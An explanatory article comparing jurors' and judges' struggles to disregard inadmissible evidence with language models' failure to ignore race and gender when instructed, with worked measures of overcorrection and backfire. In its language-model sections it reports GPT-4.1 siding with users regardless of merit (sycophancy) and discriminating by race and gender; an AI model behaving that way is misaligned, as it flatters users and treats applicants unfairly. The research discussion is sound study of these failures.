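# Why instructions to disregard information backfire in people and language models

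## What counts as disregarding information, and as a backfire?

A disregard instruction is a request not to let information you already have affect a judgement or an answer. Judges give such instructions to jurors who have heard inadmissible testimony. Employers ask recruiters to set aside an applicant's race, and exam boards ask second markers to ignore the first marker's score. People now make the same request of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have run experiments on mock jurors since the 1950s, but on language models for only a few years. In both people and models, the information often keeps some of its influence, and sometimes the result is worse than if no instruction had been given.

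In a Mississippi trial in the 1980s, Brenda Shoemaker was charged with receiving stolen goods after she returned a diamond ring for a refund to the shop from which it had disappeared. While cross-examining her, the prosecutor had got as far as "Isn't it a fact that right down here at the White's Auto Store" when the defence objected. The judge refused to declare a mistrial, but told the jurors that they might have inferred an earlier, similar incident and should not draw that inference. The judge then asked each juror to say on oath whether they could disregard the question. Eleven said they could, and the judge replaced the one who said no with the alternate. The jury convicted. In *Shoemaker v. State* (1987), six justices of the Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the conviction, on the principle that jurors follow their instructions. Three dissented, including Justice Prather, who wrote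 that the judge's explanation went much further than the prosecutor's half-question, and that asking the jurors one by one had made the inference impossible to forget.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made the same request of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The prompts described a person seeking something, such as a loan, a promotion or a scholarship, and asked for a yes or a no. Some prompts gave the person's race and gender and added the instruction "Please IGNORE all gender and race information". The researchers also ran each scenario with race and gender deleted. On average, the instruction moved the models' answers farther from those they gave without the information.

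### Three requests that are easy to confuse

The judge in Shoemaker's trial told the jurors to "completely disregard" the question and "to not have any inference" in their minds, which are two different requests. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that much of the pessimism about such instructions comes from treating them as the same. The law generally asks jurors only to leave a piece of evidence out of their reasoning, or, under a limiting instruction, to use it for one purpose and not for another; it doesn't generally ask them to forget it, which nobody can do on command. Whether people can keep evidence out of their reasoning or limit how they use it is an open question.

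A person asked not to use a fact can still remember it and even talk about it. For example, a recruiter asked not to use age can notice that an applicant is 58 and still comply. We can tell whether the recruiter complied only by checking if they ranked the applicant exactly where they would have without knowing the applicant's age.

Simulated ignorance, or answering as if one did not know something, demands more than disregarding information, because the person has to work out what they would have said without the knowledge, including any mistakes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023, although the models' training had probably exposed them to the outcomes. A model that did this faithfully would forecast worse than one that did not. By contrast, a juror who disregards a confession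 does not have to reproduce any mistakes and may still reach the right verdict on the other evidence.

In suppression, a person or model is told not to think of or mention a named thing. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a model that must describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model may never use the word and still describe cutting boards and chopping. Suppression is also difficult for models because, as *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) explains, an instruction not to mention something has to name it, and following the instruction activates some internal representation of the thing named. A disregard instruction usually concerns information that has already arrived by another route, though Prather's complaint was that the judge had supplied much of it.

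Success at one of these tasks can be mistaken for success at another. When Li and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning, about 98% of the texts made no reference to anything after the cutoff date, but the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of what had happened. Similarly, a juror who never mentions the forbidden testimony in the jury room may still be influenced by it.

### What a language model does with an instruction

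A prompt is the text that a user or developer sends to a model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context is everything the model can take into account as it produces the next token of its answer: the prompt, any earlier conversation and the answer so far.

A language model passes information through successive layers of small processing units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. Most current models also use attention, a mechanism that lets the calculation at one point in the text draw on other points, some more heavily than others. At the end of each pass, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

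Developers set a model's weights by first training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. This later stage, instruction training, is why a sentence beginning "Please ignore" has any effect.

An instruction to disregard a word adds text to the context without deleting the word, so "Black" or "female" a few lines earlier remains available to attention. An experimenter can remove the word by editing the prompt and starting again. Editing the prompt can't remove facts the model learned in training, such as who won an election, because those are stored in the weights.

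The next-token probabilities also give researchers a finer measure than the printed answer. For a yes-or-no question, they can use the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Zero means the two are equally likely. Counting only those two answers, a value of 1.0 corresponds to about a 73% chance of "yes", and 3.0 to about 95%. Log-odds can show a shift toward "yes" or "no" even when the answer stays the same.

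### Measuring what the instruction did

Prather and the majority disagreed about a comparison that nobody in the courtroom could make. It involves three judgements. Let *b* be the blinded baseline, the judgement of someone who never received the information. Let *d* be the judgement with the information and no instruction, and *i* the judgement with both. Then

*r* = (*i* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

The denominator is the influence the information has when nobody says anything about it. The numerator is the influence that remains once somebody has. Take an invented lawsuit in which jurors would award $100,000 if they knew nothing of the defendant's insurance, and $140,000 once they hear of it. The judge tells them to disregard the insurance, and they settle on one of these sums:

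| Award after the instruction | *r* | Distance from baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | $0 | Success |
| $120,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | Partial correction |
| $140,000 | 1 | $40,000 | No effect |
| $160,000 | 1.5 | $60,000 | Backfire |
| $80,000 | −0.5 | $20,000 | Overcorrection |
| $40,000 | −1.5 | $60,000 | Overcorrection and backfire |

Overcorrection means the judgement has crossed the baseline and errs in the opposite direction. Backfire means the judgement has ended up farther from the baseline, on either side, than it would have been without the instruction. Both occur together only when *r* is below −1. An award of $80,000 is an overcorrection, so the jurors' effort to be fair benefits the defendant. It is not a backfire, because it is still closer to the baseline than the $140,000 they would have awarded without the instruction.

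Published results fall in several of these rows. Li and colleagues found that telling models to forget everything after a certain date closed 48% of the distance to real ignorance, which makes *r* about 0.52. Christian and Mazor report results that give negative values of *r*. In their scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 in log-odds. When they asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95. A prompt that omits gender cannot produce a gap between men and women, so the blinded gap is zero and *r* is about −2.9. They also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user whatever the merits, by describing disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the user by an average of 9.34. When told not to be sycophantic, it leaned against the user by 5.94. *r* is therefore about −0.64,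 which means the model overcorrected, though its average lean was smaller than before.

The ratio *r* is undefined if the information had no influence to begin with, because *d* then equals *b*, even though an instruction might still move the judgement away from *b*. If the influence is small, a slight change in *i* produces a very large ratio. The instruction is meant to bring the judgement to *b*, but *b* isn't necessarily correct, since a blinded juror can be mistaken.

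Much of the legal argument is about what value of *r* would be good enough. Sklansky distinguishes between jury instructions working perfectly and working at all, and thinks their critics have demanded perfection. By his standard, a court can accept a small remainder if the error adds little to the other imperfections of a jury trial.

### How an average can hide the damage

Researchers who study discrimination often measure the gap between groups, but that gap can vanish while every individual decision gets worse. Suppose a model reviews loan applications from men and women with identical finances. The figures below are its log-odds of approval.

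| | Blinded | With gender | With gender and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Women | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap between groups | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Average absolute error | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Signed error records direction, so errors that are too high and too low cancel out, while absolute error records only distance. With gender in the prompt and no instruction, the signed errors average zero although the model misjudges everyone by half a unit. The instruction closes the gender gap completely but makes the model far more lenient with everyone, which an auditor who checked only the gap would miss. The chance of a "yes" rises from 73% for a blinded application to 95%. The same two-unit shift would move an applicant whom the blinded model would probably refuse, at −1.0, to +1.0, where the model would probably approve the loan.

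Averaging *r* would make matters worse. It is 4 for the men and −4 for the women, so the mean would be zero, the value that indicates success. Any average must therefore use the absolute values of *r*.

The invented figures exaggerate a pattern that Christian and Mazor found in both of their models. Instructions mostly shrank the differences between groups but increased the average absolute error. For GPT-4.1, that error rose from 3.85 to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender. Christian and Mazor make a similar point about sycophancy, noting that a model that unfairly backs one user and unfairly opposes another may look balanced overall, but the second error doesn't help the person harmed by the first.

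Someone who alleges discrimination between men and women needs to know the gap between the two groups, but the absolute error is a better guide to whether an instruction made a decision-maker disregard something. It measures how far each decision is from its own baseline.

### Where the baseline comes from

In a real trial, the only jury has already heard the information, so only *i* can be observed. In place of the missing measurements, courts rely on a presumption. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Greer v. Miller* (1987) that a jury is normally presumed to follow an instruction to disregard, unless there is an "overwhelming probability" that it cannot. Trial judges have to guess when that exception applies. *Mistrial declared in New Hampshire youth detention center sex abuse case* (Ramer, 2026) describes a judge who first told jurors to disregard a witness's allegations against other staff,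 then declared a mistrial when the witness returned to those allegations a few minutes later.

Experimenters do better by randomly dividing people into three groups. One never gets the information, another gets it without comment, and the third gets it with the instruction to disregard it. Experimenters then use the groups' average answers in place of *b*, *d* and *i*. Sklansky lists 33 published studies of instructions to mock jurors, with results ranging from success to backfire. But a group average doesn't show how any individual juror responded. If half the instructed group in the insurance case settled on $80,000 and half on $120,000, their average would match the baseline even though none of their individual answers did. Asking the same people before and after they learn the fact does not fully solve this, because they may remember their first answer and repeat it.

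With a model, an experimenter can delete the information from the prompt and run the same weights again, with no memory of the first attempt. Christian and Mazor did this for 65 scenarios, each in eight combinations of race and gender and once with neither, so each of the 520 decisions had a matching baseline. However, GPT-4.1 returned noticeably different probabilities for identical prompts, so the researchers had to average 50 calls to get a stable figure. Removing gender also meant changing "he" or "she" to "they", which could account for some of the measured distance from the baseline.

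Even this is impossible for knowledge in the weights, because no copy of the model went through the same training without data on one particular election. Li and colleagues took their baseline from other questions, whose answers emerged only after the models' training data ended. That comparison is sound only if the later questions were not inherently harder to forecast, which they had to test separately.

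## Do jurors and judges disregard inadmissible evidence?

Judges try to settle arguments about evidence before a trial begins, so that the jury never hears anything it shouldn't. But a witness may still mention the defendant's time in prison, or a lawyer may ask a question that gives away the answer. The judge can then tell the jurors to disregard what they heard, or declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury, which is slow and expensive. Courts much prefer the instruction. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), appeal courts in at least six American states upheld such instructions as an adequate remedy in 2023 alone.

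Courts exclude much evidence because it might mislead the jury, but they also exclude evidence that may be accurate for other reasons. They exclude evidence from illegal searches to discourage the police from conducting them, and settlement offers so that people can negotiate frankly. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) explain in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* that courts apply these protective rules whatever the effect on the accuracy of the verdict. Jurors who obey may therefore have to disregard information that would help them reach the right verdict.

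The US Supreme Court has long assumed that jurors obey instructions to disregard information. In *Lakeside v. Oregon* (1978), a defendant who did not testify asked the judge not to mention it, because telling jurors to ignore his silence would only remind them of it. The judge gave the instruction anyway, and the Supreme Court approved, saying the defendant's argument rested on "very doubtful assumptions". Three years later, in *Carter v. Kentucky*, the trial judge refused another silent defendant's request for the instruction. The Supreme Court sided with the defendant and called the instruction a "powerful tool". Tanford (1990) argues in *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* that the experimental evidence supported the opposite conclusion in both cases.

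Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that practising lawyers knew the assumption that jurors follow such instructions was "unmitigated fiction". In 1987 the Court described the assumption as more a practical compromise than a certainty. The Court also makes exceptions, as Sklansky notes. It does not trust jurors to ignore an involuntary confession. When two people are tried together, it also does not trust jurors to use one defendant's confession against that defendant alone.

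Courts have also assumed that instructions to disregard evidence can fail. John Poole, who received a life sentence in Michigan at the age of 18, complained that his lawyer had failed to object to an inadmissible statement implicating him. As Sandberg and colleagues recount, the appeal court replied that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. A defendant can thus lose an appeal whether or not the lawyer objected, because courts can assume that the instruction worked in the first case and would have failed in the second.

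### The insurance experiment and its successors

The best-known evidence of a backfire comes from the University of Chicago Jury Project in the 1950s. Researchers played adults eligible for jury service a recording of a mock trial in which a passenger sued a driver after a collision that was fairly clearly the driver's fault. They varied only what the jurors heard about the driver's insurance, which American courts normally keep from juries.

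In results Dale Broeder published in 1959, juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned the driver was insured. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told the jurors to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000.

The experiment had no blinded baseline, because the juries that awarded $33,000 knew the driver was uninsured. Sklansky cites research on recordings of real civil juries in Arizona, whose members often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it in court. An uninformed jury would probably have guessed too, and so awarded between $33,000 and $37,000. The result would still be a backfire, since $46,000 is farther than $37,000 from any baseline below $41,500.

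The experiment's small size is a more serious weakness. Only 30 juries took part and 28 of them found for the passenger, so each average is based on nine or ten awards if the groups were equal in size. A single jury awarding about $80,000 more could account for most of the gap between $37,000 and $46,000.

It is also unclear whether the judge's instruction caused the backfire. Broeder blamed the "fuss" over the insurance, and that fuss included the lawyer's objection. Wilson, Spellman and York (2014), in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, point out that earlier experiments could not separate the effect of an objection from that of the testimony. They added conditions that could, and found that an objection made jurors rely more on incriminating testimony, while a random interruption made them rely on it less. They conclude that jurors take an objection as a sign that one side is worried.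 If so, the objection may have caused some of the backfire that seems to come from the instruction.

In 1973, Stanley Sue, Ronald Smith and Cathy Caldwell tested how jurors were affected by an incriminating recording that the authorities had obtained illegally. By Tanford's account, the recording raised the conviction rate by 26% when jurors heard it without comment and by 35% when the judge told them to disregard it. That would make *r*, the share of the influence that remains after the instruction, about 1.35. Wistrich and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding no backfire. They emphasise that the recording swayed jurors when the other evidence was weak but made no difference when that evidence was strong, whatever the judge did.

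Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery (1977) found that jurors ignored a police officer's testimony when the judge merely ruled it inadmissible, but used it when the judge also admonished them to disregard it. According to Tanford, the admonition made jurors more willing to convict when the testimony was incriminating and more willing to acquit when it was favourable. But the legal ground for excluding the testimony was bizarre. As Sklansky points out, the lawyer objected that the officer's stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer saw the defendant do. Jurors who couldn't make sense of that objection may have wondered what the lawyer was trying to hide.

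In the 1980s Jonathan Casper, a political scientist at Northwestern University, studied how jurors decide claims against the police for illegal searches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), jurors awarded punitive damages in 52% of cases when they knew that the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and in more than 65% when the search had found nothing or when they did not know the result. Jurors seemed unable to disregard the result even when a judge ordered them to. These figures do not show whether the instruction reduced the result's influence.

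### How often instructions backfire

Sorted by the brief summaries that Sklansky gives, the 33 experiments in his list divide as follows:

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Backfire | 5 |
| No effect, or jurors violated the instruction | 10 |
| Influence reduced, or not eliminated | 4 |
| Jurors followed the instruction | 4 |
| Worked for some jurors or in some conditions | 9 |
| Evidence had no influence to begin with | 1 |

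Five of the results, about 15% of the total, are backfires, including Broeder's experiment and Wolf and Montgomery's. In a third, from 1978, sensational evidence biased jurors only if a lawyer objected to it or the judge excluded it. In a fourth, from 1994, a judge's instruction to ignore evidence raised by a dissenting juror only drew attention to it. The fifth is one of two articles by Sarah Tanford and Michele Cox about defendants' earlier convictions, but the surveys disagree about which one. Sklansky counts the 1987 article as the backfire and the 1988 article as an ordinary failure, while Wistrich and colleagues do the reverse.

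Partial correction looks rare in this table partly because of how researchers designed the experiments. Some compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, so any remaining influence looks like failure, even if the instruction removed most of the evidence's effect. At least three of the ten failures have this flaw. Sklansky likens it to testing a drug by comparing patients who take it with people who were never ill.

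*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis that combines the measured effects from 175 tests in 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it favored, even after the judge instructed jurors to disregard it. The remaining influence was small but robust. Steblay and colleagues stress that the instruction does not eliminate the influence, while Sklansky stresses that it reduces it. Both statements describe an *r* between 0 and 1, which means that the instruction typically removes part of the influence and that a true backfire is the exception.

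Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence favouring the prosecution kept more influence when the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it had been obtained illegally. It kept less when the judge explained that it was unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay (a report of something said outside court). The effect was also smaller when there was a general reminder at the end of the trial to ignore anything inadmissible. When a lawyer objected to evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute increased the evidence's influence, which fits Wilson and colleagues' findings about objections.

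Judges' instructions of other kinds also often have weak effects. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 150 effects, in which the average correlation between giving an instruction and jurors' behaviour was 0.07 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The New Jersey instruction, which warns jurors about the limits of eyewitness memory, was one exception and substantially reduced their reliance on weak identifications.

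Some instructions may fail because jurors barely notice them. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024), a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' decisions. When asked directly, 25% of the participants did not remember hearing the warning, which is enough to explain why they failed to follow it without a theory of resistance or mental control.

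### Why the reason for exclusion matters

Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) ran the clearest test of whether jurors care why evidence is inadmissible. They gave college students a summary of a murder trial in which the case against the defendant was weak. Three of the four groups also learned of a recorded telephone call in which the defendant made incriminating statements. The defence objected to the recording, and the judge either allowed it or told jurors to disregard it for one of two reasons. Wistrich and colleagues give the proportion of each group that found the defendant guilty, from which *r* follows:

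| What jurors heard | Guilty | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 24% | |
| Recording allowed | 79% | |
| Recording excluded because the police had no warrant | 55% | 0.56 |
| Recording excluded because it was mostly inaudible | 24% | 0 |

On average, jurors completely disregarded the recording when they had reason to think it worthless. When the only problem was how the police had obtained it, more than half of its influence remained. The instruction may have removed even less than these figures suggest, because the 79% comes from jurors who heard the judge overrule an objection. If overruled objections give evidence extra weight, fewer jurors would have voted guilty had nobody objected to the recording.

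The same pattern appears outside the courtroom. Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt, in which students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. Students who had heard nothing bad about her gave her 9.33, and students who had heard an unflattering story gave her 6.58. The rating was 6.71 when the storyteller added that she probably shouldn't have mentioned it, and 8.09 when she said she had been thinking of somebody else. The share of the story's effect that remained, *r*, was about 0.95 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

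Many researchers explain this by jurors' wish to reach a just verdict. Jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a recording made without a warrant is as informative as one made with a warrant. If the judge instead says that the recording is inaudible, jurors learn that it is unreliable, and would have good reason to drop it even if the judge left the choice to them. Kassin and Sommers's experiment therefore shows that people can discount evidence they no longer believe, but it is a much weaker test of whether they can set aside evidence they still believe.

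If jurors care most about justice, they might be especially reluctant to ignore evidence that could save an innocent person. In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* (1981), Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan showed 288 mock jurors videotapes of a simulated trial. Inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour made the jurors less likely to convict, but inadmissible evidence against the defendant did not make them more likely to convict. However, the incriminating evidence was only a police officer's opinion, and Tanford objects that the researchers never checked whether it would have influenced anyone without an instruction to disregard it. If it wouldn't have, the result doesn't show that the jurors followed the instruction.

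Explaining why evidence is inadmissible can make jurors less likely to disregard it. In a study by Kerri Pickel (1995), college students listened to a theft trial in which the judge excluded either hearsay or the defendant's earlier conviction, with or without giving the legal basis. According to Sklansky's summary, students disregarded the hearsay whether or not the judge explained the ruling, but disregarded the conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. Pickel suspected that the difference came from what the students already thought it fair to consider. Jurors who think a defendant's earlier conviction is obviously relevant may see the legal explanation as a poor excuse for hiding it.

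Pickel's result is compatible with the average benefit that Steblay and colleagues found. The explanations that helped in their analysis mostly gave jurors reasons to think the evidence was weak or irrelevant, whereas a legal rule that jurors find unfair gives them no reason to think so.

However, the wish for a just verdict cannot by itself raise *r* above 1. A juror who simply refuses to follow the instruction will give the evidence the same weight it would have had without the instruction, which makes *r* equal to 1.

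Psychological reactance is one possible explanation for why instructions to disregard evidence backfire. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel someone is restricting their freedom, they want the forbidden thing more. Brehm and colleagues found that people considered a piece of music more attractive once they could no longer choose it. In another experiment, people who had supported a position largely reversed their view when told they had "no choice" but to agree with it. Jurors might likewise resent a judge who tells them what they may think about.

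Reactance would explain why a stronger order produced worse compliance in Wolf and Montgomery's study. Wilson and colleagues report that the jurors who received the firm admonition also expressed a greater desire to consider the testimony. Reactance alone is a weaker explanation for Kassin and Sommers's experiment, where the judge restricted the jurors' freedom in both conditions that excluded the evidence, but only one group resisted. It also can't explain why some mock jurors overcorrect, as Sommers and Kassin found in 2001.

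### Judges are jurors too

In a trial without a jury, the judge sees the evidence, rules on whether it is admissible, and then decides the case. American courts presume that judges can disregard evidence they have ruled inadmissible. One might expect judges to do this better than jurors because they know what the rules are for, have practice, and usually make the ruling themselves, so they have no one else's order to resent.

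Wistrich and colleagues tested whether 265 sitting judges at five training conferences could disregard inadmissible information. They wrote seven scenarios, each in versions with and without such information, and compared the decisions of judges who received different versions.

In one scenario, a delivery company's truck hit a 31-year-old teacher, who lost an arm. The company admitted fault, and the judge had to set damages for pain and suffering after failing to help the parties settle. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded a particular sum during the settlement talks, along with a reminder that those talks were inadmissible. The researchers expected the demand to act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

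| Demand | Mean award without it | Mean award with it | Median without it | Median with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 | $1,396,000 | $612,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| $10 million | $808,000 | $2,210,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

The demands affected a typical award less than they affected the mean. The low demand cut the mean by more than half but the median by only a sixth, because it reduced the most generous awards most. Still, both demands shifted awards throughout the range, and the rise in the median from $700,000 to $1 million is a large effect for a number the judges were supposed to ignore.

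The judges also struggled to disregard a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. But a confession that the police obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer did not noticeably affect their verdicts. Knowing what a search had found also did not noticeably affect their rulings on whether the police had probable cause for it, although Casper's jurors had failed at a similar task.

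Wistrich and colleagues observe that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules more seriously than rules about settlement talks, or may have had more practice applying them. The experiments may also have missed a small effect, which is easy to do. In an early version of the sexual-history scenario, only 4 of 33 judges convicted without the information and 1 of 33 with it, which left so little room for a difference that the researchers had to rewrite the case.

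No group of judges received the information as admissible evidence, so the study can't show whether judges partly corrected for it or whether excluding it backfired. But the study does help explain why people fail to disregard information. Judges who excluded the evidence themselves are unlikely to be rebelling against the exclusion, and judges who want to do justice have little reason to let a $10 million opening demand influence the damages for an arm injury. The settlement results suggest that people can fail to disregard information even when they are willing to try.

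An earlier experiment also suggests that legal training offers limited protection against the influence of inadmissible evidence. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1994) told judges and ordinary adults that a defendant had taken safety measures after an accident, which the law does not allow as proof of fault. The evidence influenced both groups to a similar extent. However, the judges read that a previous judge had made the ruling on the evidence, so resentment of that judge's decision could have affected their responses.

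### What mock trials can and cannot show

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. Sklansky doesn't think this matters much, because researchers who compared mock jurors with real ones have found no large, consistent differences in how they reason. He is more troubled that participants in most of the experiments gave a verdict on their own, whereas real jurors have to defend their reasoning to one another and can object when somebody brings up forbidden evidence.

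Several experiments support him. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed to work completely for jurors who deliberated and only partly for those who did not. The jurors changed their verdicts but not their private beliefs about the defendant. The law requires only that the verdict change, so an experiment that measured only beliefs would have missed the instruction's success. Kamala London and Narina Nunez (2000) found that many jurors who had received an instruction based on the defendant's legal rights switched from guilty to not guilty during deliberation.

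The evidence on deliberation is limited. Only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues pooled measured verdicts after deliberation. Sklansky writes that no evidence suggests deliberation makes compliance worse, but Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob in which deliberation strengthened the effect of inadmissible evidence.

Some experiments also tested instructions that had little chance of working. In one, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's earlier conviction only to help them decide who had robbed the bank. Sklansky observes that this permits the inference the law wants to prevent, that someone who robbed before probably robbed again. In a 2008 experiment by Linda Demaine, jurors followed an elaborate instruction to disregard police testimony but not a minimal one. Sandberg and colleagues likewise lowered conviction rates by adding extra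 measures to the usual instruction.

Sklansky suspects that psychologists have made the instructions look worse than they are, since many set out to prove the courts wrong. He gives the example of a 1973 experiment at the London School of Economics. Hearing about an earlier, similar offence made mock jurors more likely to convict, but an instruction to disregard it removed the effect entirely. Later authors have reported that the instruction worked in only one of the two cases tested, worked slightly, or didn't work at all.

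That is good evidence of careless citation, but it doesn't show how many successful experiments went unpublished. Steblay and colleagues calculated that it would take a large number of missing studies with null results to explain away the influence that survives an instruction. We can't tell from their calculation how much smaller that influence would be if every study had been published. The studies could also understate the influence, because jurors who know that researchers are watching may be unusually careful to follow the rules.

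Sklansky found that researchers had reproduced almost none of the specific results he listed, even when they used similar designs. For example, an unpublished attempt to repeat Sue, Smith and Caldwell's experiment failed. This is a good reason to give more weight to the pooled finding of partial correction than to any single dramatic backfire, including Broeder's.

Whether partial correction is good enough depends on why the law excludes the evidence. Sklansky argues that a rule meant to influence behaviour outside court can succeed without perfect obedience, because police officers have less reason to break the law if doing so becomes less useful. In Kassin and Sommers's experiment, 24% of jurors voted guilty when they had never heard about the recording made without a warrant, compared with 79% when the judge allowed it and 55% when the judge excluded it. The instruction thus removed about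 44% of what the police stood to gain from the recording, but the defendant still faced jurors who were more than twice as likely to vote guilty as those who had never heard about it.

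## Do language models ignore what a prompt tells them to ignore?

Jurors often fail to disregard evidence, but an early experiment suggested that language models might do better. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 questions about decisions such as whether to grant someone a visa or approve a loan, then varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts.

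The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" between a given group and 60-year-old white men. Without added instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, favoured people of other races over white people, and was less favourable to people over 60.

The researchers then added various sentences to the prompts, and two worked especially well. In one, they told the model that the law forbids discrimination. In the other, they said that a technical quirk had forced the user to send the full profile, and asked the model to decide as it would have if the profile had omitted the protected characteristics. Each cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of a "yes".

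Tamkin and colleagues recognised that a model could get a perfect score by giving everyone the same answer. They therefore compared the model's answers before and after each addition to the prompt, and found a correlation of about 0.92 for these two additions. But the earlier answers already reflected race and gender, so resembling them is not evidence that the model disregarded anything. Correlation also fails to detect any shift that affects everyone equally. If an instruction added two units to the log-odds of approval for every application, the old and new log-odds would still correlate perfectly, although the model would approve many more people.

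Christian and Mazor adapted these scenarios for their own experiment and found faults in them. In one, a "yes" meant permanently suspending the person's account, although the method relied on "yes" always being good for the person. Of the sets of prompts that should have differed only by race, 91% also differed in other ways. For example, one prompt described a 60-year-old white woman applying to join the military as "elderly", and another described a 60-year-old Hispanic woman as "young". These other differences may explain some of Claude 2.0's apparent discrimination.

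### Comparing each decision with its blinded version

Christian and Mazor rebuilt 65 of the scenarios from fixed templates so that only race, gender and the related grammar could vary. They compared each answer with the same model's blinded answer. The models included GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

They tested three one-sentence instructions, and a longer exchange that included a rewritten scenario. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer in log-odds, regardless of direction:

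| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

By this measure, every instruction backfired in both models. Asking what the model would have decided without the information produced the largest errors, even though this asks directly for the blinded judgement. It more than doubled GPT-4.1's average distance from its blinded answers and quadrupled Qwen's.

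The gaps between groups mostly shrank at the same time but did not disappear. Both models still favoured Black people under all three one-sentence instructions. Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger when the prompt told it to ignore gender or asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's gender.

Some of the added error was leniency towards everyone. When told to ignore race and gender, both models were more likely to say "yes" than when they had never been given that information. The "if you didn't know" question made a "yes" much more likely, particularly in cases where the blinded model would have said no.

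In individual scenarios, an instruction could also reverse the bias. This happened to GPT-4.1 in the scholarship scenario described earlier. Qwen's bias in the same scenario reversed in the opposite direction, from favouring women by 0.22 without an instruction to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate, so *r* is about −5.4. That is both an overcorrection and a backfire, though the ratio is so large partly because the original bias was small.

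The longer exchange gave the models more help. The user presented the full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender. The researchers inserted a correct rewrite as the model's own reply, so that a poor one wouldn't spoil the test. The user then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the rewrite.

After this exchange, race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect on either model's answers. But GPT-4.1's answers were nearly twice as far from its blinded answers as they had been without any instruction, and Qwen's were nearly three times as far. GPT-4.1 had become too lenient and Qwen too strict. The blinded prompt contained the same redacted scenario, so the difference came from the rest of the conversation. Self-blinding removes that conversation by sending the redacted scenario to a fresh copy of the model.

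Log-odds can make the practical damage look larger than it is. An increase in log-odds from 5 to 9 raises the chance of a "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.99%, which would change hardly any printed answers. We therefore can't work out from an average distance of 9.24 how many people would have received a different decision.

The experiment also can't show how much of the added error is related to race or gender, because the blinded prompts didn't include the instructions. A sentence such as "Do not discriminate" might make a model more lenient even towards someone whose race it doesn't know. The error would then be a side effect of the sentence rather than a failure to disregard race, though it would still be a problem for anyone who wanted the blinded decision. For Qwen, the researchers also supplied the opening words of each answer, which varied with the instruction and may have contributed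 to the errors. They didn't do this for GPT-4.1, so it can't explain that model's errors.

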